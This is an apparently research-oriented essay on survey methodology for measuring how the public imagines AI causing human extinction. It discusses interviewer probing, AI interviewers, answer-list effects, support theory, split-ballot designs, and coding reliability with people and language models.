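People readily agree with an interviewer. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment run at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, with 1,800 Americans. In one version of the survey, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether it had understood correctly. When the answers were reasons for views on the economy, people confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, but human coders agreed with only 67%. Some of that gap may be because people know what they meant better than a coder does. But across the survey's questions, fewer than 5% of people chose "none of the above", while coders thought it applied to 10% to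 40% of answers. If people accept a wrong summary of their own words this easily, many will also say yes to a leading follow-up question such as "So it would use weapons?"

Follow-up questions can affect which topics appear in interview data. AI Impacts asked AI researchers, not members of the public, what evidence for existential risk they found most convincing, and then tried to cover misalignment and power-seeking in follow-up questions. This is a sensible way to collect expert arguments, but a count of the interviews that mention power-seeking would partly reflect the interviewers' questions.

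Another set of expert interviews shows why counts from small studies shouldn't be reported as population shares. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. It would be wrong to report that 80% of AI researchers think so, because Field and colleagues had looked for people who had worked on or thought about the subject, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts.

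Even a perfectly random sample of 30 would be too small. If 6 of 30 people mention starvation, the share in the population could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Small samples are much better at discovering beliefs than at counting them. If 10% of the public hold a belief and would mention it in an interview, the chance that at least one of 30 people brings it up is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

so the interviews would very probably find it. This is why the method ends with a larger survey, although that survey uses printed options, which have effects of their own.

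### What members of the public have said

No published study appears to have used interviews with follow-up questions to ask the public how AI would cause extinction. The largest set of interviews that touches on the subject is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, an AI interviewer based on the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and it adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude also coded the interviews and could assign more than one concern to each.

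Anthropic reports that 6.7% raised existential risk, the smallest of its 13 main categories of concern. If that is a share of everyone who took part, it comes to about 5,400 people. The category includes AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned as well as AI that causes extinction, so some of these people may not have been thinking of anyone's death. Other fears of catastrophe are probably counted in other categories. "Malicious use" (13.0%) includes both bioweapons and scams, and "autonomy and agency" (21.9%) includes both AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive.

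None of these categories records a mechanism. Under existential risk, Anthropic quotes a software engineer who said, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." That gives a condition and an outcome but no cause of death. The interviewer may have asked the engineer to elaborate, and other interviewees may have described a means in detail. Recoding the roughly 5,400 transcripts for means of extinction would be a good way to find out and require no new interviews.

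The 6.7% is a poor guide to the general public. Everyone in the study used Claude and had chosen to be interviewed, and Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have kept people's attention on the positive. Participants were also describing their fears about AI to an AI whose maker would read the answers. The higher figure from YouGov's AI interviews, 20%, doesn't show that those participants were more worried, because a question about what to tell the heads of AI companies invites people to raise the biggest issues they can think of.

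Slingshot Strategies let 1,087 Americans speak their answers in the spring of 2026, which takes less effort than typing them. The main worries it reports are weak regulation, job loss and misinformation, and its published findings have no category for extinction. One 79-year-old woman reasoned that robots don't buy consumer goods, so mass unemployment would mean that "the whole economy collapses". She may have expected people to starve, or only a bad recession. She was talking to a recording, so no interviewer could ask what she thought would happen next.

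Focus groups have produced even less countable data. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) mentions dozens of them and lists concerns such as job loss and AI in the wrong hands, but doesn't say how many people raised each. Counting would be difficult anyway, because people in a group hear each other, and one person saying "Skynet" gives everyone else a prompt. A coder should therefore record who raised each idea first and treat later mentions as prompted.

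### Whether automated probes add detail or ideas

Human interviewers are expensive, so most interview studies are small, but AI interviewers can question thousands of people. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. Groups with similar attitudes on standard survey questions had markedly different mental models of migration. People who give the same likelihood of extinction may differ just as much in how they imagine it happening.

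Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested how much follow-up questions add. They randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. Some people got one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", and others talked to an AI instructed to ask up to three follow-up questions and never to ask leading ones. People interviewed by the AI gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than those who got the fixed question. On average, a given reason came up in 24% of AI interviews and 14% of answers to the fixed question.

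Part of that gain may come from asking more than once. A fairer comparison would have included a group who were asked a fixed "Anything else?" three times. The effect on counts is large whatever the cause. If probing had a similar effect on how many extinction mechanisms people name, the share naming a virus could rise from 14% to 24% with no change in what anyone believed, and a newspaper comparing two surveys might report that fear of viruses was growing.

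It is less clear whether people already had the extra material in mind. In the NORC experiment, a single probe asking for more detail made answers more specific and better explained, but people didn't use a more varied vocabulary. Barari and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may not have systematically introduced new concepts. This is reassuring but weak evidence about mechanisms, because a respondent can add a mechanism by typing the single word "virus", which would barely change a measure of vocabulary. In a smaller experiment with 151 people, *From Prompts to Probes* (2025), AI follow-up questions tailored to each answer increased both the length of answers and their range of themes.

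The economists Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) argue that AI interviews avoid priming (putting ideas into people's heads) as long as the questions don't lead. That may be true of the topics people mention, but explaining an opinion can change it. Austin and colleagues repeated their closed questions later in the survey. People the AI questioned about their first answer were more likely to change it than people who got no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. On average, their answers became slightly more extreme. A survey about extinction should therefore ask how likely people think extinction is before any probing, and treat a second rating as a measure of the interview's effect.

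An AI interviewer may also ask leading questions despite being told not to, since the AI in that experiment sometimes ignored its limit of three follow-up questions. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which people skipped fewer questions with AI phone interviewers than on a web form, but the risk of leading questions was higher. Coders should therefore read the interviewer's side of each transcript too, and mark any mechanism that the interviewer named first.

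The choice of AI model also affects how much the interviewer probes. Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 shortly before their study. With the same instructions, GPT-5 asked so many probing questions that the interviews became far too long, and they went back to GPT-4o. If a pollster repeated an AI interview every year with the latest model, more people might name a mechanism only because the newer model asked more follow-up questions.

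## How answer options change the pathways people report

A closed question suggests a list of answers, just as an interviewer who asks "Would it use weapons?" suggests one. No published survey asks how AI could cause human extinction, so the best evidence on how a list affects answers comes from questions about what could cause extinction. The closest match is a pair of British surveys.

In 2024, Elsey and Moss asked British adults to write down three likely causes of extinction, and 9% named AI. A year earlier, 17% had chosen "robots/artificial intelligence" from a list, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*. These figures suggest that a list nearly doubles the share of people who name AI. But the list had the opposite effect for climate change, which 58% wrote down and only 38% chose from the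 list.

The number of answers can explain the climate figures. YouGov let people choose up to three causes, but its percentages add up to only about two per person, whereas nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three. Dividing each percentage by the average number of answers gives each cause's approximate share of all answers:

| Cause | People who wrote it, 2024 | Share of written answers | People who chose it, 2023 | Share of choices |
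|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Nuclear war | 42% | 14% | 55% | 28% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 12% | 29% | 15% |
| Asteroids and similar | 25% | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| AI | 9% | 3% | 17% | 8.5% |

Climate change has the same share in both surveys. Nuclear war's share is twice as high in YouGov's, but adding Elsey and Moss's separate category for other wars brings war to about 25% of the written answers, close to YouGov's 28%. AI's share is nearly three times as high in YouGov's survey, and that difference is harder to account for. Some people who wrote only "technology" might have ticked AI on a list, which would explain part of it.

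Elsey and Moss guess that people either hadn't thought of AI or felt silly writing it, and either explanation would produce this pattern. The list might remind people of an idea they didn't have in mind, or it might reassure them that an idea they already had is an acceptable answer.

The comparison has serious limits because the surveys were run at different times and asked different questions. With the same list, YouGov's figure for AI had been 7% in February 2022, so 15 months of news changed it by more than the gap between the two British surveys. The figure for nuclear war rose even faster, from 43% in January 2022 to 61% soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, as YouGov reported at the time. Elsey and Moss asked about the next 100 years, while the wording in YouGov's January 2022 results sets no time limit, which gives people more reason to choose slow or distant dangers.

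Other free-text surveys don't show the same gap. The Existential Risk Observatory's British figure for 2024 was 19%, slightly above YouGov's 17%. In the United States, 24% named AI in the Observatory's December 2025 survey, while 16% had chosen it from a list that August in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If nearly everyone in the Observatory's survey listed three causes, AI made up about 8% of the answers in both American surveys. Perhaps by 2025 most people who would choose AI from a list also thought of it without one, or perhaps the Observatory's small sample from Prolific was unusual. Either way, the British result is a reason to test the effect of a list but doesn't measure it.

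### One choice, three choices or a rating

Lists also differ from each other. Two American polls from April 2023 produced figures for AI that look impossible to reconcile:

| Poll | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Chose the single most likely of five causes | 4% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Rated how likely each of nine causes was to end humanity | 44% at least somewhat likely |
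| YouGov, August 2025 | Chose up to three of eleven causes, or "other" | 16% |

Both April figures can be right. Someone who ranks AI just behind nuclear war would choose nuclear war in the poll by Rethink Priorities (2023) but could call both likely in the YouGov poll. A single choice measures which danger people rank first, while a rating measures whether a danger passes some threshold, which people can set low because they don't have to choose between dangers. Choosing up to three falls between the two, although the later date may also have affected the 16%.

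A pollster who turned the question of how AI could cause extinction into a list would also have to decide whether people choose one mechanism or rate each one separately. If people could choose only one, so many might choose nuclear weapons that few would choose starvation. If they rated ten mechanisms separately, they might rate most of them "likely".

YouGov's 2025 list also gives a rough idea of how many people tick an option just because it is listed. A zombie apocalypse got 3% and an alien invasion 2%. Some of these people were probably joking or clicking at random, and they could have ticked AI for the same reasons. Such answers can't account for much of AI's 16%, but in a survey of mechanisms they would be a good reason to ignore any option that got only 2% or 3%.

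### More concern about AI than about extinction

In an April 2023 poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about the possible end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

The probability of human extinction from any cause can't be lower than the probability of extinction by AI alone. The same logic should roughly apply to concern, because anyone concerned that AI will end humanity is concerned about one way humanity could end. The three-point gap for AI is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons is not. Since 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, at least 23% of the sample expressed that concern without having said they were concerned about humanity ending.

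YouGov concluded that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable reading is that a person asked about the end of the human race in general may think of the sun burning out in billions of years and feel no concern. A question about nuclear weapons may then remind them of a danger that could arrive next week. Their second answer may be closer to what they believe, because the first question gave them so little to think about.

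"Concerned" is also a vague word. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Respondents could easily switch between these meanings when a question names a cause.

### Mechanisms missing from the list

Respondents can choose only from the options the researcher lists. For the American version of their Public First poll, Dupont and colleagues asked 2,052 adults in March 2023 about a list of risks from advanced AI. Increasing unemployment came first with 44%, followed by more dangerous military robots with 34%. Misinformation and an AI trying to "take over or destroy human civilisation" each got 30%.

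These figures are not a ranking of how Americans think AI would kill people, because only the option about military robots includes something that could kill anyone. Even those who chose that option may have been thinking of ordinary wars. The takeover option combines two outcomes and gives no mechanism. Someone who expected an AI to design a virus could have chosen it, but the result wouldn't show that.

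The order might have been quite different if respondents hadn't chosen from a list. In 2025, Pew asked Americans who saw high risks from AI to write down their main reason, and 9% cited job loss and 9% cited AI taking over. Pew's question, respondents and date were all different, so the drop from 44% to 9% doesn't measure the effect of a list. But Pew's result does make unemployment's clear lead look less secure.

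Experiments on other subjects show how large the effect can be. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review one in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Half the sample answered in their own words, and the other half chose from five options:

| What people preferred | Chose it from the list | Wrote or said something similar |
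|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |

Nearly 60% of the answers to the open-ended question didn't fit any of the five options. Many people wanted pleasant work or good conditions, which Schuman and Presser hadn't listed. But 99% of those who saw the list chose one of its five answers, so someone with only the closed results would have thought the list was complete. Schuman and Presser wrote a better list based on the free answers. It still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words, and the open and closed questions still produced different results.

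In another of their experiments, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, but only 4.6% brought it up unprompted, according to Psych Web's *Other problems with polls*. In a 1986 example recounted by Good Authority, only 1% of Americans volunteered "the invention of the computer" as the most important event or change of the previous half century, while about 30% chose it from a list. Many who chose it may have thought the question was about wars and politics until they saw an invention among the options. Similarly, a person who reads "how would it happen?" may describe who starts the disaster, and realize that the researcher wants a cause of death only after seeing options such as "a virus" and "starvation".

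### Why "other" doesn't fix an incomplete list

Researchers usually add an "other" option to catch whatever they forgot. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well this works. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into six named branches, such as the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

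People who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The faults on those branches still belonged in the count, so this group should have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They spread most of the missing cases over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they moved only about half as many cases to "all other problems" as they should have.

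A list of extinction mechanisms without disease would probably have the same problem. Many people who would have chosen disease would pick nuclear weapons or a robot army instead of writing it under "other", and the pollster would report more fear of those two. So the low share for "other" in YouGov's August 2025 poll, 5%, is weak evidence that the poll's eleven causes cover what Americans have in mind.

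Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A pollster who listed "an engineered virus" and "a disease that leaks from a laboratory" separately could therefore expect a higher total for disease than one who listed "disease" once. Asking respondents for numbers that add up to 100 wouldn't prevent this, because participants in the car study were already dividing up 100 cases.

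### Why a list of ways makes extinction seem more likely

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge the probability of descriptions, not of events. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*P*(*A* rather than *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

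where *s* is the support. Breaking a description into its parts, which they call unpacking, usually raises its support because each part reminds people of something they would have overlooked. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%, although the three together mean exactly the same thing.

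Suppose a respondent gives "AI causes human extinction" a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause human extinction" a support of 9. The respondent will put the risk at 1/10, or 10%. If the pollster instead asks about extinction "through a virus, nuclear war, starvation or any other way", and each of those four has a support of 0.5, the total is 2. The answer rises to 2/11, or about 18%, even though the respondent has learned no new facts about AI.

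Listing ways for humanity to survive, such as engineers switching the AI off or governments banning it in time, would instead lower the estimated chance of extinction. A pollster can therefore raise or lower the estimate with a list that contains nothing false.

People might raise their estimates because they take the list as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking participants to estimate the percentage of married couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. Nobody could take that digit as a hint, yet the average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies than when they judged the probability of a single case, so asking "in how many of 100 such futures?" may be safer than asking "how likely?"

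Longer descriptions don't always have this effect. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an October 2025 experiment in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 to 4. One group read a single sentence about each issue, and the other also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence mentioned the possible "end of all life on earth". Average concern was only 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

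Travis M. takes this to mean that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew surveys of concern much. That seems fair, but both groups saw the same 16 issues, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a pollster adds, removes or splits an issue. Fischhoff and colleagues found that, with the car, extra detail made little difference, but splitting or removing a branch changed people's judgments.

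### Examples inside an open-ended question

An example in the question can also suggest answers, even without a list of options. If the how question ended with "for example, by starting a nuclear war", some people would copy the example. Others would infer that the researcher wants a cause of death and would name a different one instead of writing "it takes over". Both effects would probably raise the share of answers with a mechanism, and researchers couldn't tell from the total how much of the rise came from copying.

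The respondents who objected to the Center for AI Safety's comparison with nuclear war show how readily people focus on an example. To show respondents how much detail to give, a researcher could use an example from another subject, such as an asteroid impact whose dust makes crops fail. Even that might lead more people to write about starvation.

How a survey describes AI might also affect what people picture. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and about two months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspected might bring hostile machines to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

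But people don't react to every hint. YouGov first asked 20,810 Americans about AI ending humanity just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". It dropped that lead-in from its later poll of 1,000 people, and 46% were concerned both times. In the later poll, it also tried three wordings of a question about pausing AI development, each on a random third of the sample. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the warning about profound risks and 60% with arguments from both sides. Chance could easily produce differences this small. A general warning seems to influence people less than naming a particular answer, perhaps because most had already heard that AI might be dangerous.

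### The case for lists

People hold many views that don't come to mind in the few seconds they give a text box, so a list can capture views that free text misses. Surveys of media habits often show respondents a list of newspapers because people forget some of those they have read. Kalton and Schuman write that such reminders lead people to report more, although part of the increase may come from people who place an old memory in the wrong week. A similar mistake in a question about extinction would be to recognize "an engineered virus" from a film and tick it as one's own expectation.

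Picking an answer from a list can reveal real knowledge, though. In the American National Election Studies of 2000, only 8% of respondents could fully describe William Rehnquist's job when they saw his name. In a survey three years later, 63% picked the chief justice's name from a list. Some were guessing, but surely many knew who he was and would have struggled to put his title into words.

Lists also reduce the advantage of people who write easily. A person who would never type a paragraph about supply chains can still tick "running out of food". Critics of open-ended questions have argued that the answers reflect what comes to mind easily more than what matters to people. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested this in an experiment and found that, on balance, the answers did reflect people's important concerns. That finding is more encouraging for questions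 about politics, which people discuss often, than for the how question, which most respondents have probably never heard before.

Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open-ended ones, provided the list of answer options is good. Researchers need open-ended answers first to build such a list. Chang, Ferguson and colleagues note that these answers can reveal concerns investigators didn't foresee. Travis M. searched the internet for concerns about AI but still didn't include the environmental effects of data centers or a possible financial bubble, both of which became more prominent during the study.

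Surveys that ask how AI could cause human extinction should show the text box before the list of answer options, just as mental models interviewers use neutral probes before they suggest topics.

### Trends and group differences

Schuman and Jacqueline Scott proposed a different solution in 1987, after running more comparisons of open and closed questions. The polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006) quotes them as recommending that researchers give up on measuring preferences "in an absolute sense" and instead describe changes over time and differences between groups. Any bias from the format should then affect both sides of the comparison. By this standard, YouGov's British series is more useful than any single figure in it, because it shows that the share choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023 on the same kind of question.

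Differences between groups are less reliable. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. That gap could be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause. Yet when YouGov asked about AI by itself in 2026, liberals were clearly more concerned than conservatives.

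Climate change probably explains much of this, and it may also explain why Reform UK voters stood out in the British study. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change but only 12% of Republicans did, so more Republicans were free to choose AI.

Differences between groups depended on the answer format in Schuman and Presser's question about jobs. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from a list, but not to mention them when answering in their own words. In two follow-up experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open-ended answers showed no clear pattern. A finding that older people are more likely to expect AI to cause nuclear war, for example, would therefore need support from both formats.

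### An experiment for the how question

A split-ballot experiment could measure these effects for the how question. Everyone would first rate how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four versions and ask for the single most likely way it would happen:

| Version | What people see |
|---|---|
| A | "If AI did cause human extinction, how do you think it would happen?" and a text box |
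| B | The same question and text box, plus "for example, by starting a nuclear war" |
| C | The same question with a list of mechanisms in random order, including disease |
| D | The same list without disease |

The mechanisms on the list should come from open-ended answers in a pilot survey. Versions C and D would also need the options "another way (please describe)", "I don't know how" and "AI couldn't cause human extinction". Without the last two, people who would leave a text box empty or reject the premise would have to choose a mechanism, making the list seem more influential than it is. Coders would sort the written answers into the list's categories without knowing whether each answer came from version A or B.

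Suppose 6% write about disease in version A and 20% choose it in version C, so the list adds 14 points. If the people who would have chosen disease all notice that it is missing from version D, "another way" should be 20 points higher there than in version C. If it is only 5 points higher, most of them chose a different option, and comparing the other options in C and D would show which mechanisms they moved to. Version B would show how many more people mention nuclear war after reading about it, and whether those mentions replace other mechanisms or bare assertions.

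The samples would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual level of significance, each version needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. For a difference between 10% and 15%, that comes to about 680 per version, or some 2,700 altogether, which is no more than many of the polls on AI and extinction already include. Weighting the results, or comparing groups such as Democrats and Republicans, would take more.

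A fifth version could test whether people leave out an answer because they forget it or because it embarrasses them. It would use the text box from version A but add that people give all kinds of answers, "including some that sound like science fiction". This reassures people without naming a mechanism. If many more people wrote about killer robots than in version A, then embarrassment had kept some people from mentioning them in version A.

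Kalton and Schuman warn that split-ballot experiments show whether answers depend on the form of a question, but usually not which form is better. To help judge that, the researchers could ask a random third of the people who ticked "disease" to explain in their own words how AI would cause it. Someone who describes an AI ordering genetic material from a laboratory was probably not just reacting to the word "disease". Someone who writes "it just seemed the most likely one" may have had no mechanism in mind before reading the list.

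## Checking the coding, by people and by language models

A coder who sometimes counts "it takes over" as a mechanism and sometimes as a bare assertion could create a difference between versions A and B that the question didn't cause. To guard against this, two people usually code the same answers separately and then compare their spreadsheets.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 400 answers to the how question names a mechanism, meaning something that would kill people:

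| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| First coder says no | 20 | 220 | 240 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 400 |

They agree on 340 answers, or 85%. But they would often agree even if they ticked boxes without reading anything. The first coder says yes 40% of the time and the second 35%. Two people ticking at random at those rates would both say yes to 14% of answers (0.40 × 0.35) and both say no to 39% (0.60 × 0.65), so they would agree 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

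κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Next, the same coders look for answers in which disease kills people. Both say yes to 6 answers and no to 376, and each marks 9 that the other doesn't. Their agreement rises to 95.5%, but kappa is only 0.38 because each coder marks just 15 answers (3.75%), which puts chance agreement at 92.8%.

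A coder who entered "no" for all 400 answers without reading them would agree with the first coder on 385, or 96.25%. That is a higher rate of agreement than the careful second coder achieved, but the kappa would be zero.

The coders' disagreement doesn't show in the totals either. Both careful coders would report that 3.75% of people mentioned disease, but they agree on only 6 of the 15 answers that each coded as disease. If the researchers then asked what sort of person expects a disease, they would be studying largely different people depending on who did the coding.

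Kappa can also understate agreement. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of conversations with voice chatbots, some codes applied to nearly every conversation. For these codes, kappa was zero or undefined even when the human coder and the language model agreed on almost every conversation, so the study relied mainly on raw agreement. Relying on raw agreement makes sense if the exceptions don't matter, but in an extinction survey researchers want to count the few answers about disease.

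Pooling all the categories into one kappa hides how well raters agree on the rare ones. In *DistressBench* (2026), three raters judged chatbots' replies to people in distress against a list of criteria. Kappa was 0.64 for all the judgments pooled but 0.43 when averaged over the kinds of criteria. Most of that gap came from how rare or common the criteria were, and little from real confusion among the raters. A low kappa for a rare pathway is therefore a reason to reread the disputed answers, but it doesn't prove that the coders were careless.

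A small random sample contains too few answers in a rare category to measure agreement on it reliably. Suppose two coders check 100 answers, agree on two about disease and each mark one more that the other doesn't. Kappa is 0.66. If the second coder changes their mind about one of the two shared answers, it drops to 0.39. A better check for a rare category uses an enriched sample, which includes every answer that a coder, a keyword search or a language model flagged, plus a random selection of the rest. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an enriched sample to check a category that came up only about 10% of the time, and its kappas still had wide margins of error. A kappa from an enriched sample isn't comparable with one from a random sample, because the category is more common in the enriched sample.

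Many studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two invented examples, alpha is 0.68 and 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it also works with more than two coders and with missing codes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses the common thresholds, which treat an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable. When answers can have several codes, *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) uses a version of alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets. For example, a coder who enters "disease" and one who enters "disease" and "nuclear weapons" are counted as disagreeing less than two coders who share no codes.

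### Why mistakes inflate rare categories

Two coders can agree and both be wrong, so a team needs reference codes to measure mistakes. These usually come from experienced coders who discuss each disputed answer until they agree on how to code it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers (5%) belong under disease. A coder correctly includes 90% of them (45) but also wrongly includes 5% of the other 950 (47.5). The reported share is 9.25%, nearly double the true share, and more than half of the answers in the category don't belong there. The coder's error rates are low, but 19 times as many answers could be wrongly included as could be missed.

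With *p* for the true share, *s* for the share of true cases the coder catches and *f* for the share of other answers the coder wrongly includes,

reported share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The same coder would slightly understate a common category. If half of all answers truly belonged in one, the coder would report 47.5%. With these error rates, the coder overstates any category with a true share below a third and understates any with a share above it, so answers look more evenly spread across pathways than they are. The coder would also understate changes over time. If the true share for disease doubled from 5% to 10%, the reported share would rise only from 9.25% to 13.5%.

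The correction is unreliable for rare categories because it depends on knowing *f* precisely. If the team measures *f* as 5% from 200 answers that don't belong, its true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.2%. When a category has only a few dozen answers, rereading all of them is usually better. Here, that removes the 47.5 false ones and leaves 4.5%, which is too low only because the coder missed five answers.

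### Coding with a language model

A language model can code thousands of answers in an afternoon. The researchers first write a coding scheme, as they would for people. A program then sends the model the survey question, the scheme and a single answer, such as "it makes a bug we cant cure". The model replies with a category, such as "disease", and the program enters a 1 in the column for that category. The program starts a new conversation for each answer, so that an answer about nuclear war can't affect how the model codes the next one. The researchers usually also lower a setting called temperature to make the model's replies less random.

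Before researchers trust the model's coding, people code a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's choices. If their codes often differ from the model's, the researchers rewrite the unclear rules and test the new instructions on a fresh sample, because they have already fitted the rules to the old one. They should also record the exact version of the model so that others can repeat the work.

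*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a quick version of this process. People named a political issue that mattered to them, and an AI tool proposed 15 categories, which the researchers checked. The two researchers and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then coded the same 50 answers, with an alpha of 0.81, and the model coded the rest. This agreement is reassuring for the common issues, but 50 answers across 15 categories average only about three per category, so the check can't show much about the rare ones.

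Rethink Priorities was more cautious in its British study. Elsey and Moss had GPT-4o-mini assign each answer to a category and rate how well it fitted. In a separate step, the model checked each assignment and confirmed or disputed it. Elsey and Moss thought the model's choices were very good, but they hadn't fully assessed the model, so people looked at every answer and corrected the category where necessary. This was much faster than coding from scratch because the answers were sorted by category, rating and whether the model had disputed the category. A person could skim hundreds of variations on "nuclear war" and slow down at the doubtful ones.

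Once the model has sorted the answers into categories, people can easily spot one that doesn't belong, but they have to search the other categories to find one the model missed. People who see a suggested category may also accept it too readily, as respondents in the NORC experiment did with a chatbot's summaries of their own words. Coding a few hundred answers without seeing the model's suggestions would have shown how often that happened.

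O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL tried automated coding with BERTopic, a program that groups texts by similarity, but gave it up and coded by hand. Karanam writes that the team's knowledge of debates about AI let them notice nuances that an automated topic model might miss.

This isn't much evidence against language models, because BERTopic, unlike a language model, finds its own clusters and can't follow a rule such as "count radiation but not accidents at power stations". The two teams also had very different material, since "asteroid" needs no interpretation and a researcher's paragraph about misuse may need a lot. Neither team gives a figure for coder agreement in its account of its method, so we can't say which coded more consistently.

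### How well models code survey answers

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, tested three models on 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys. Two researchers had already coded the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements. The test used the F1 score, which is high only when a model both finds most of the answers in a category and includes few that don't belong. Averaged over all categories, GPT-4o scored around 0.7. After extra training on 4,048 of the hand-coded answers, it scored 0.87 on the remaining 1,024.

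All three models scored around 0.9 on obvious reasons such as money or fun, but well below their average on "no reason" and "other", with scores between 0.02 and 0.3. They often failed to code replies like "don't know" or "xxx" at all. In a survey asking how AI would cause extinction, these two categories would hold the non-answers and the most unusual mechanisms. Errors there would change both the denominator for percentages and the list of ideas people gave.

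In a newer test, the model also had to invent the categories. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, gave GPT-5.4 and human coders 903 answers from European doctoral students. They compared the results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two coders agree on whether a pair of answers belongs in the same category or different ones. It is 0 for random sorting and 1 for identical sorting. Agreement averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.35 for a question about money to 0.85 for one asking whether the student had anything to add. Bergmann and colleagues say the differences are comparable to typical human consistency, but only one person coded each question, so they did not measure how well two people would have agreed.

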